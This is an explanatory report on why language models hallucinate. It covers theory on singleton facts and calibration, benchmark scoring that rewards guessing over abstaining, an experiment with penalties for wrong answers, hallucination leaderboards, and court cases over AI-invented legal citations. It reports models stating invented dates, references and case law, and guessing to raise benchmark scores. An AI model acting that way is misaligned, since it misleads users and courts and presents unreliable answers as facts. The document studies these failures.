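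The algorithm behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training text. For an unseen person, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training text for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore does not cure the problem, because the model learns how often the writers abstain rather than which facts it lacks. If the writers decline to give a person's birthday 30 per cent of the time, a calibrated model that has never seen the date will decline 30 per cent of the time and invent a date the other 70 per cent.

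No one has shown that the singleton rate for real birthdays is 20 per cent. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which changes how many facts appear only once. More data would not necessarily lower the rate, because Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural datasets a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. They could equally be lower, for example if most users ask about celebrities. Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum might be lower in practice, because real documents contain several facts and the facts overlap. The best support for the idealised account is a follow-up experiment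 by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, which Kalai and colleagues say largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Errors with other causes

Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Missing information cannot be the main explanation, and both papers point instead to the model, which has to store article titles in the same parameters as everything else.

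The link between judging and writing also covers errors of this type, because a poor model is also poor at judging. Consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". Old programs that used only the previous two words had to choose between "her" and "his" based only on "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, such a program must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that looks further back can use "She" or "He" to choose the right word.

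Counting letters is a more recent case. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, though the correct answer is 1. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. A developer who sees a high error rate therefore has to find out whether the model lacks the fact or handles it badly, because a better model can correct only the bad handling.

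### Giving up calibration

A model that abstains can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate because it need not be calibrated. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and 20 per cent of questions concern people it does not cover. A model could answer "I don't know" for these people and give the memorised date for everyone else, so it would never be wrong. All of its output would lie above the threshold, but only 80 per cent of real text would match those answers, since real text gives a date for the other 20 per cent. Its miscalibration is 20 points, which reduces the minimum error rate to zero.

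Pretraining discourages a model from saying "I don't know". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. If that text gives a birthday the model has not seen, a model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates has a penalty of about 5.9. A model that put 99 per cent on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates has a penalty of about 10.5, and one that put all its probability on "I don't know" has an infinite penalty. To predict well, a model therefore has to assign probability to specific dates even when it has no information about which is correct.

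Later training can reward different behaviour. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. OpenAI's researchers make the same point with a program that anyone could build. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums like 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala said in a talk in December 2025 that nothing in principle stops later training from reducing hallucination to zero.

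There is some evidence that later training reduces calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than writing statements freely. Kalai and Vempala also say that their own measure of calibration may take too much computation to apply to many models.

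Losing calibration here means only that the model's output no longer has the same mix of statements as the text it learned from. The model can still have accurate probabilities internally and use them to decide when to abstain. But losing calibration does not by itself prevent errors. A model that answers "3 March" for everybody, for example, is badly calibrated and almost always wrong.

To abstain correctly, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. OpenAI argues that this can be easier for a small model than a large one. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little must estimate its confidence in each answer.

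A model loses little by abstaining on arbitrary facts. If it declines to guess a birthday it never saw in training, it gives up an answer that had a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In undecidable domains, by contrast, a system that never errs must decline some questions it could have settled with more time.

### Why accuracy stays below 100 per cent

OpenAI claims that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, but also that hallucinations are not inevitable. Both claims can be true because a model can abstain. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, so the two add up to 100 per cent only if the model never abstains.

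Suppose that users ask a model 3,650 birthday questions, and that it has memorised 2,920 of the dates but never seen the other 730. If it guesses those 730, it will on average get two right and 728 wrong, for an accuracy of 80.05 per cent and a hallucination rate of 19.95 per cent. If it abstains on them instead, its hallucination rate falls to zero and its accuracy falls only to 80 per cent.

To reach 100 per cent accuracy, the model would need all 730 missing dates, some of which may not be recorded anywhere. OpenAI adds that some questions are too ambiguous to answer until the user clarifies them.

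### What retrieval can supply

Retrieval means that a system searches a collection of documents before it answers and passes what it finds to the model. This breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, that the model's output depends only on its training examples. The proof could treat an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn after training, because nothing the model had access to depended on it. This is no longer true once the model can read a register of births. If the register covers 600 of the 730 missing people, and the system finds and reads every entry correctly, the model must guess or abstain on only the remaining 130.

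Kalai and Vempala recommend letting a model consult a database of facts, even if developers build it entirely from the training text. Such a database can help with references to articles, which were in the training text but which the model failed to store reliably. It cannot supply birthdays that the text left out, so only documents from outside the training text can reduce the missing mass.

Retrieval also makes errors easier to catch. Once a model has the right page, answering a question about a birthday is like summarising or translating a document, because someone can compare each statement with the text and remove any that it doesn't support. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why models must make unsupported statements in such tasks, although models do make them. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction for GPT-4 in these errors than in errors on open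 questions.

The search can still fail, because the date may be unpublished, or the page that gives it may be hard to find, out of date or wrong. The model must then either guess or abstain, as before, and OpenAI's researchers point out that a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing. Searching also doesn't help much with errors that aren't caused by missing facts. For example, a model can miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word is in the question.

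## Benchmarks that reward guessing

Later training can teach a chatbot to say it doesn't know instead of inventing a birthday, but companies judge that training partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring helps hallucination persist, because a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

### How a penalty changes the best strategy

In the earlier birthday example, the model had memorised 2,920 dates and guessed the 730 it was missing. Guessing added two correct answers on average, and the 728 false dates would not lower its score on a test that counts only correct answers. If those 730 questions were multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would add about 180 correct answers.

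Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer must have some chance of being correct, and even a 1 per cent chance of a point gives a higher expected score than the zero for abstaining.

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

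p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90 per cent. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a penalty of only 1/364 of a point would cancel the benefit of guessing.

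Examiners who dislike negative marks can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns zero, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Neither scheme is new. Many school exams deduct marks for errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should abstain.

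The paper also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

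When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, 21.8 per cent against 20.2, but its error rate rose to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

### What popular benchmarks give for "I don't know"

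Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common this scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine benchmarks made by others. The other two leaderboards are for SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks on these leaderboards give no credit for abstaining.

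Some of the nine benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. On SWE-bench, models try to repair real software, and a faulty repair scores the same as an admission that the model could not find one.

The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A model could therefore score higher by inventing part of an answer than by admitting that it has none.

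Humanity's Last Exam also requires models to state their confidence in each answer, and it reports their calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. If a model reports zero confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and the highest possible when all of them are right, even though it never hallucinates in the second case.

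Some tests do reward abstention. One in the wider HELM collection describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But this test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not on the leaderboard listed first.

### An experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. A question might state that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. The usual tests have closed rubrics, which means the model is not given the rule.

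In February 2026 the researchers tested how each kind of scoring would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With this safeguard, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". They ran four leading models of the time on all of SimpleQA, with and without the safeguard. The table gives the average score per question.

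| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
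| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy. The check lowered it by 13 percentage points for Grok 4, 10 for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for GPT-5 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first column minus the second is the error rate. The check cut the error rate from about 47 to 15 per cent for Grok 4, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 28 to 9 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

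With a penalty of one point per error, the check improved all four scores even when the models were not told the rule, so the penalty alone makes the check worth adopting. Stating the rule also lets a model adapt. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that each error would lose a point. Claude Opus 4.5 had been withholding answers, and its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when the question included an instruction to guess.

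The researchers used a different check for the third column of scores. Errors carry no penalty there, so abstaining can't raise the score, and the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points come from that choice. They still show that a developer could build one system that guesses on an accuracy test and abstains elsewhere, provided the system is told which scoring rule applies.

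The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9 points. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

A model can thus respond to a threshold without complying with it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tested open models with stated scoring rules, also found that scores depend on how graders recognise an abstention. At a 75 per cent threshold, two ways of scoring OLMo 3 Final differed by 0.309 points. Most of that gap, 0.273 points, came from counting a reply as an abstention whenever its first sentence contained an abstention phrase.

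Kalai and colleagues tested only one benchmark and one safeguard, which they chose for its simplicity. They ran each model on default settings, so the table is not a fair comparison between companies. The safeguard needs three model calls per question instead of one, and it misses any error that the model makes twice.

### Why nobody wants to abstain first

The table also shows that if only xAI had adopted the check, Grok 4 would have made about two thirds fewer errors. But its accuracy would have dropped from 49 to 36 per cent, and it would have fallen from a tie with GPT-5 for second place to last place, one point behind Claude Opus 4.5.

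If all four companies had added the check, the accuracies would have been 61, 42, 36 and 34 per cent, and no model would have fallen behind one it had previously beaten. But Anthropic, at 34 per cent, could then have overtaken xAI, at 36, by dropping the check, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37 per cent without it. An agreement among companies to make their models abstain more would be fragile as long as customers compared models by accuracy.

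When a benchmark deducts 1 point per error, each company gains by adopting the check, whatever its rivals do. Grok 4 would have risen from last place to second if xAI alone had adopted it. This is why Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* describes the remedy as industry-wide coordination on evaluation metrics. The method is known, but its success depends on the people who run benchmarks and the customers who read them.

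Benchmark makers have a similar problem, because companies choose which results to publicise. Kalai and colleagues say that SimpleQA's designers did not intend accuracy to be its headline figure, but that Google used it that way when announcing Gemini 3. Even an excellent new hallucination test can therefore have little influence. Kalai and colleagues would rather add penalties for wrong answers and stated scoring rules to the benchmarks that companies already compete on.

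### Objections to the proposal

People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary benchmarks are closer to real use in this respect. A model might learn to be careful when a question states a penalty but keep guessing when it does not. The researchers reply that testing a model at several penalties measures whether it can adjust its caution at all. A hospital could then state a threshold once, in its chatbot's standing instructions, so that patients would not have to.

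That does not help a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot a question. The model has to infer that a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with unstated penalties, suited to each context, could test this ability, though they admit that comparing harms is difficult. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

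Users may also prefer a chatbot that always answers confidently. If many do, companies have a commercial reason to keep models guessing, however benchmarks score them. Kalai and colleagues offer no evidence on what users prefer, so they identify one pressure towards guessing but don't show that it is the largest. Their proposal can accommodate such users, because a model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. But it gives companies no reason to set a higher confidence threshold if their customers dislike abstentions.

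Three of the paper's four authors also have a possible conflict of interest, because they work or have worked for OpenAI, which competes on these rankings. They disclose this, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, declares no competing interests. Kalai and colleagues place much of the responsibility on benchmark makers, but OpenAI decides how to train its own models and which scores to advertise.

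The conflict of interest matters less for the arithmetic, which anyone can check, and for the experiment, whose code is public. The results don't especially favour OpenAI either. Its o4-mini is the clearest example of reckless guessing. Without the check, its GPT-5 tied for second on accuracy but came third when a point was deducted for each error, whether or not the question stated that rule.

### Who has changed the scoring

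Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Kalai and colleagues think the score's 50 per cent confidence threshold will not suit every use but is arguably better than a threshold of zero.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, made a bigger change with *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score also subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

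Artificial Analysis then added this hallucination test to its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where it is harder to ignore than as a separate test. The same revision removed three older benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten in the 2025 survey. AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a general survey of the field, lists the hallucination test under factuality.

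By late November 2026, AA-Omniscience made up 15 per cent of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy counts for 10 per cent, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for the other 5 per cent. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

Suppose a model scored with this formula answers 1,800 of 3,000 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. It earns 6 index points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 11. Suppose it then answers 120 of the questions it skipped. Its total falls to 10.94 if half of those answers are right and rises to 11.03 if 60 per cent are. This model therefore gains from guessing only when it is somewhat more than 50 per cent sure.

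Other parts of the index still reward guessing. A revised, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10 per cent of the index, and Artificial Analysis scores it by correct answers alone. Several of the programming tests give credit only if the work passes every check, so a failed attempt scores no lower than giving up.

Outside the index, the company runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding invented material to a good document, but it does not encourage the model to abstain, because a document with a material hallucination scores the same as no document.

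### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test of 3,000 questions. Models answer without search or other tools, and another language model grades the replies. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 per cent and Command A+ with 14 per cent.

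The company's formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one. A rate of 4 per cent therefore does not mean that 4 per cent of the model's answers were false. By this formula, the birthday model that guesses all 730 missing dates has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, because every date it didn't get right was false. As a share of all questions, the measure used earlier, its rate is 19.95 per cent.

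A model can achieve a low rate on this measure by abstaining often. Argon's net score was not among the three highest, the lowest of which was 46. With a 4 per cent hallucination rate, it must therefore have answered at most about half of the questions correctly, and abstained or given only a partial answer on at least about half.

In the published figures, different models led on accuracy and on net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so about 22 per cent of its responses were wrong and the other 10 per cent were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate by the company's definition was therefore about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Together these imply that about 59 per cent of its responses were right, 5 per cent were wrong, and the rest were abstentions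 or partial answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 thus gave about 9 more correct answers and about 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can easily check each answer may prefer Claude Fable 5.1 for its extra correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Models have probably improved on this kind of test, but the scores don't directly show by how much. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. In spring 2026, the lowest hallucination rate it listed was 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20. The October revision then dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones and added others, so the company warns against comparing scores across the two versions. It also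 reports that most models score lower on the new set, which makes a top score of 54 more impressive.

These rates come from deliberately difficult questions, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get false answers. Artificial Analysis reports that, across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which is some evidence that the models have not simply memorised the public questions.

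## Invented citations in court filings

Even the best chatbots still state some falsehoods, so people who rely on them need ways to catch errors. Courts have faced this problem since 2023. They don't control how companies train models, but they can decide who is responsible for a false statement in a signed document.

The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the passenger's lawyers had limited access to federal case law and used ChatGPT for their research. To support their argument, they cited at least six earlier decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed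 a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, both for the original mistake and for standing by the fake decisions. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and occasionally if AI use was only alleged.

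Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Many entries record only a warning. The median amount was $3,000 in American orders against lawyers that specified a sum.

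The worldwide number of cases per quarter may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The latest figures could still grow because he keeps finding older decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, more than the 117 cases she gives for the fourth quarter.

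Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also gives three reasons the database misses cases: many invented citations escape notice, judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and most state trial court decisions never reach the collections that Charlotin can easily search. A fall in the count could mean that lawyers make fewer mistakes, or that judges write about them less often.

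Researchers have a better measure for scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. This method finds errors that nobody has complained about. Researchers could audit federal court filings the same way, because a single system, PACER, holds them. But most American cases are in state courts, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and no single collection covers those.

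### The asylum case with two invented precedents

*LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Mike Singh Sethi, a lawyer for a family seeking asylum, had filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them.

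The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes in their reply. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two non-existent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to replace them with two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, and called the originals typographical errors. The judges found that the replacements didn't support the brief either. Sethi had cited "Lay" on how to treat evidence from witnesses who cannot appear in person, a subject *Lai* does not discuss.

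At the hearing Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. He also revealed that the brief's writer was not yet licensed to practise law, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The judges then found real cases misdescribed in a second brief, and five fake citations, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again, in two of Sethi's other appeals.

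The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs*, a forum post by adversecounsel (2026), reports that for two years every lawyer at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing, and certify that the signer has checked the citations. The court had already ruled in the family's favour in November 2025, so the fake citations did not lose them the case.

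The judges relied on existing rules and needed no new law on AI. Federal rules required lawyers to support their arguments with authorities and to sign every brief, and the court treats the signature as a promise that the signer has reviewed it. California's professional rules add duties of competence, diligence and candour. On this reasoning, lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief containing a false citation, whether it came from a chatbot or a person. The judges added that they might have been more lenient if the two lawyers had admitted the cause of the false citations at once.

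### Punishing, disclosing, checking and suing

Courts can punish offenders under their existing powers, as the Ninth Circuit did. The law firm Steptoe describes a harsher example from June 2026 in *The Weekly Inference*. Both sides in a Mississippi dispute over fees had cited invented cases, so the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district's courts for two years.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked the output. Several commenters thought the rule unnecessary, and the court dropped it, choosing to rely on its existing powers. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod wrote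 that the existing rules were well equipped for such cases, but also that the problem was getting worse. Rules that are adequate for punishing a lawyer may still do little to deter others.

Some lawyers reoffend even after a warning. Scientific American reports that one promised the Alabama Supreme Court he would not cite invented cases again, then cited another at the end of the next sentence. Punishment may still deter other lawyers, since those it scares into checking every citation never appear in the database. It is more clearly limited against people who represent themselves, who account for 59 per cent of the American entries. A court can't suspend them because they have no licence, but it can make them pay costs or dismiss their claims.

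Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI. A disclosure alerts the judge to a risk, but it doesn't show whether the citations are right, and it depends on the signer knowing how the document was written. Sethi and Rounds said their firm prohibited AI, so a disclosure form might only have repeated their denial.

Florida has moved from requiring disclosure of AI use to requiring accurate citations. Its local courts had set different requirements, which Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) calls a patchwork. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced them with one rule, under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also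 covers people without lawyers.

Florida leaves the checking to the signer, but a court could do part of it automatically. Free Law Project, the non-profit group for which Hicks writes, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. If courts ran it on each new filing, they could catch many fakes before a judge or an opponent spent time on them. Someone would still have to check the flagged citations, because a genuine one may be missing from the collection. The software would also have to compare case names, since the citation for one invented case in *Mata* led to a real but different case.

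Asking a chatbot to check its own draft is no substitute for a lawyer checking it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

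The law could also make the company behind a chatbot pay for false statements it makes up. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes American law on the subject as a patchwork without coherent safeguards. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him, but the airline was liable as the business using the chatbot on its website, not as the maker of the model. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over an accusation ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI warns users about such errors.

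Suing the maker of an AI tool over invented citations in a court filing would often be difficult, because the tool is unknown. By Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers do not identify it. A lawyer can also look up a citation far more easily than a developer can guarantee every answer. The argument for holding the maker liable is stronger when the user has no legal training.

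Liability, much like a penalty for wrong answers on a benchmark, would give companies a reason to make their models abstain. But a company might then have its chatbot decline all legal questions, which would leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help. Li and colleagues also warn that as systems become more accurate, people may trust them too much and stop checking.

### Whether tighter rules have worked

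There is no good evidence that cases have become rarer where courts tightened their rules. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison, and the database can't replace one. The worldwide count was already falling in the spring, before Florida's rule could have had much effect. Decisions also lag behind filings (the fine in *Fletcher* came about five months after the faulty brief), so many decisions from the summer of 2026 concern documents filed before the Florida rule existed. A court that adopts a stricter rule may also look harder for violations, which would raise its count even if errors were becoming rarer.

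A better test would randomly sample briefs from before and after a rule change, in courts that made the change and courts that didn't, and look up every citation. Better chatbots would affect both groups, so comparing how much the rate of invented citations changed in each would give some idea of the rule's effect.

### Citations are easier to check than arguments

An American case citation gives the volume and page of a published series of decisions. The brief in *LNU* placed "Eduardo v. Garland" at 28 F.4th 742, which means page 742 of volume 28 of the Federal Reporter, Fourth Series. Anyone can look there and see that the case is missing, without knowing any asylum law. Chatbots can easily imitate this format, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP, so a fake citation looks genuine until someone checks it.

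Other errors take more work to find. The table is based on Hicks's list of legal mistakes and what catches them, with examples from *LNU* where available.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "Eduardo v. Garland" | A free online lookup |
| Real case that does not support the point | A case about a late request to reopen proceedings, cited on translation errors | Careful reading of the case |
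| Case that a later court has overturned | A precedent that no longer applies | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Harmful argument | Conceding a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Suppose a brief cites 40 cases. Software can look them all up almost at once, but a lawyer who needs half an hour to read each one will spend 20 hours. Reading them may not settle whether they support the brief's argument, because that is often what the two sides are disputing.

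The Ninth Circuit judges think that misrepresented cases may be more dangerous than invented ones, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, since invented ones are much easier to detect. An AI tool that retrieves real cases before it writes should invent fewer cases, but it can still misrepresent the ones it retrieves.

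Courts can enforce a rule that every citation must exist, and they can punish lawyers who grossly misdescribe a source. A rule that every argument must be sound would be harder to enforce, because judges would have to redo the lawyer's work and might still disagree.

An easy check also needs someone with a reason to do it. In court, the opposing side can gain by exposing a fake citation, although the government's lawyers in *LNU* did not do so. References in scientific papers are about as easy to look up, and authors put their names to them, but reviewers have no client who benefits when they find a false one. Yin found that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the invented references. When a chatbot gives medical advice to someone at home, there may be no citation to look up, no professional who has signed the answer and no opponent looking for mistakes.

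## The proof that a short explanation cannot capture a whole model

A lawyer can look up a citation without knowing how a chatbot produced it. When there is nothing to look up, it would help to know how the model works. Ideally, a short text would let anyone predict how the model will respond to any input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that a good model of a complex subject cannot have such a text. They set out four conditions that cannot all hold together:

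- The environment is complex, so no short program produces the correct answers from the questions.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so it fixes the model's behaviour on every input.

Any three of the four conditions can hold together. If the task is to repeat the input, "it repeats the input" completely explains a perfect model. A bad model that always answers "yes" is just as easy to explain. A file with all of a model's code and parameters is completely faithful, but nobody can understand it. A one-page summary can be readable if it is allowed to leave things out.

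### Complexity and perplexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The text "01" repeated a million times has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than the sequences, so fewer than one sequence in 1,000 has such a program.

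The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can calculate the complexity of every text. Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, the length of the shortest program that prints the answer given the question as input.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that answer is 8, and its log perplexity is 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. Log perplexity is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and about 8.5 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays. Pretraining reduces log perplexity.

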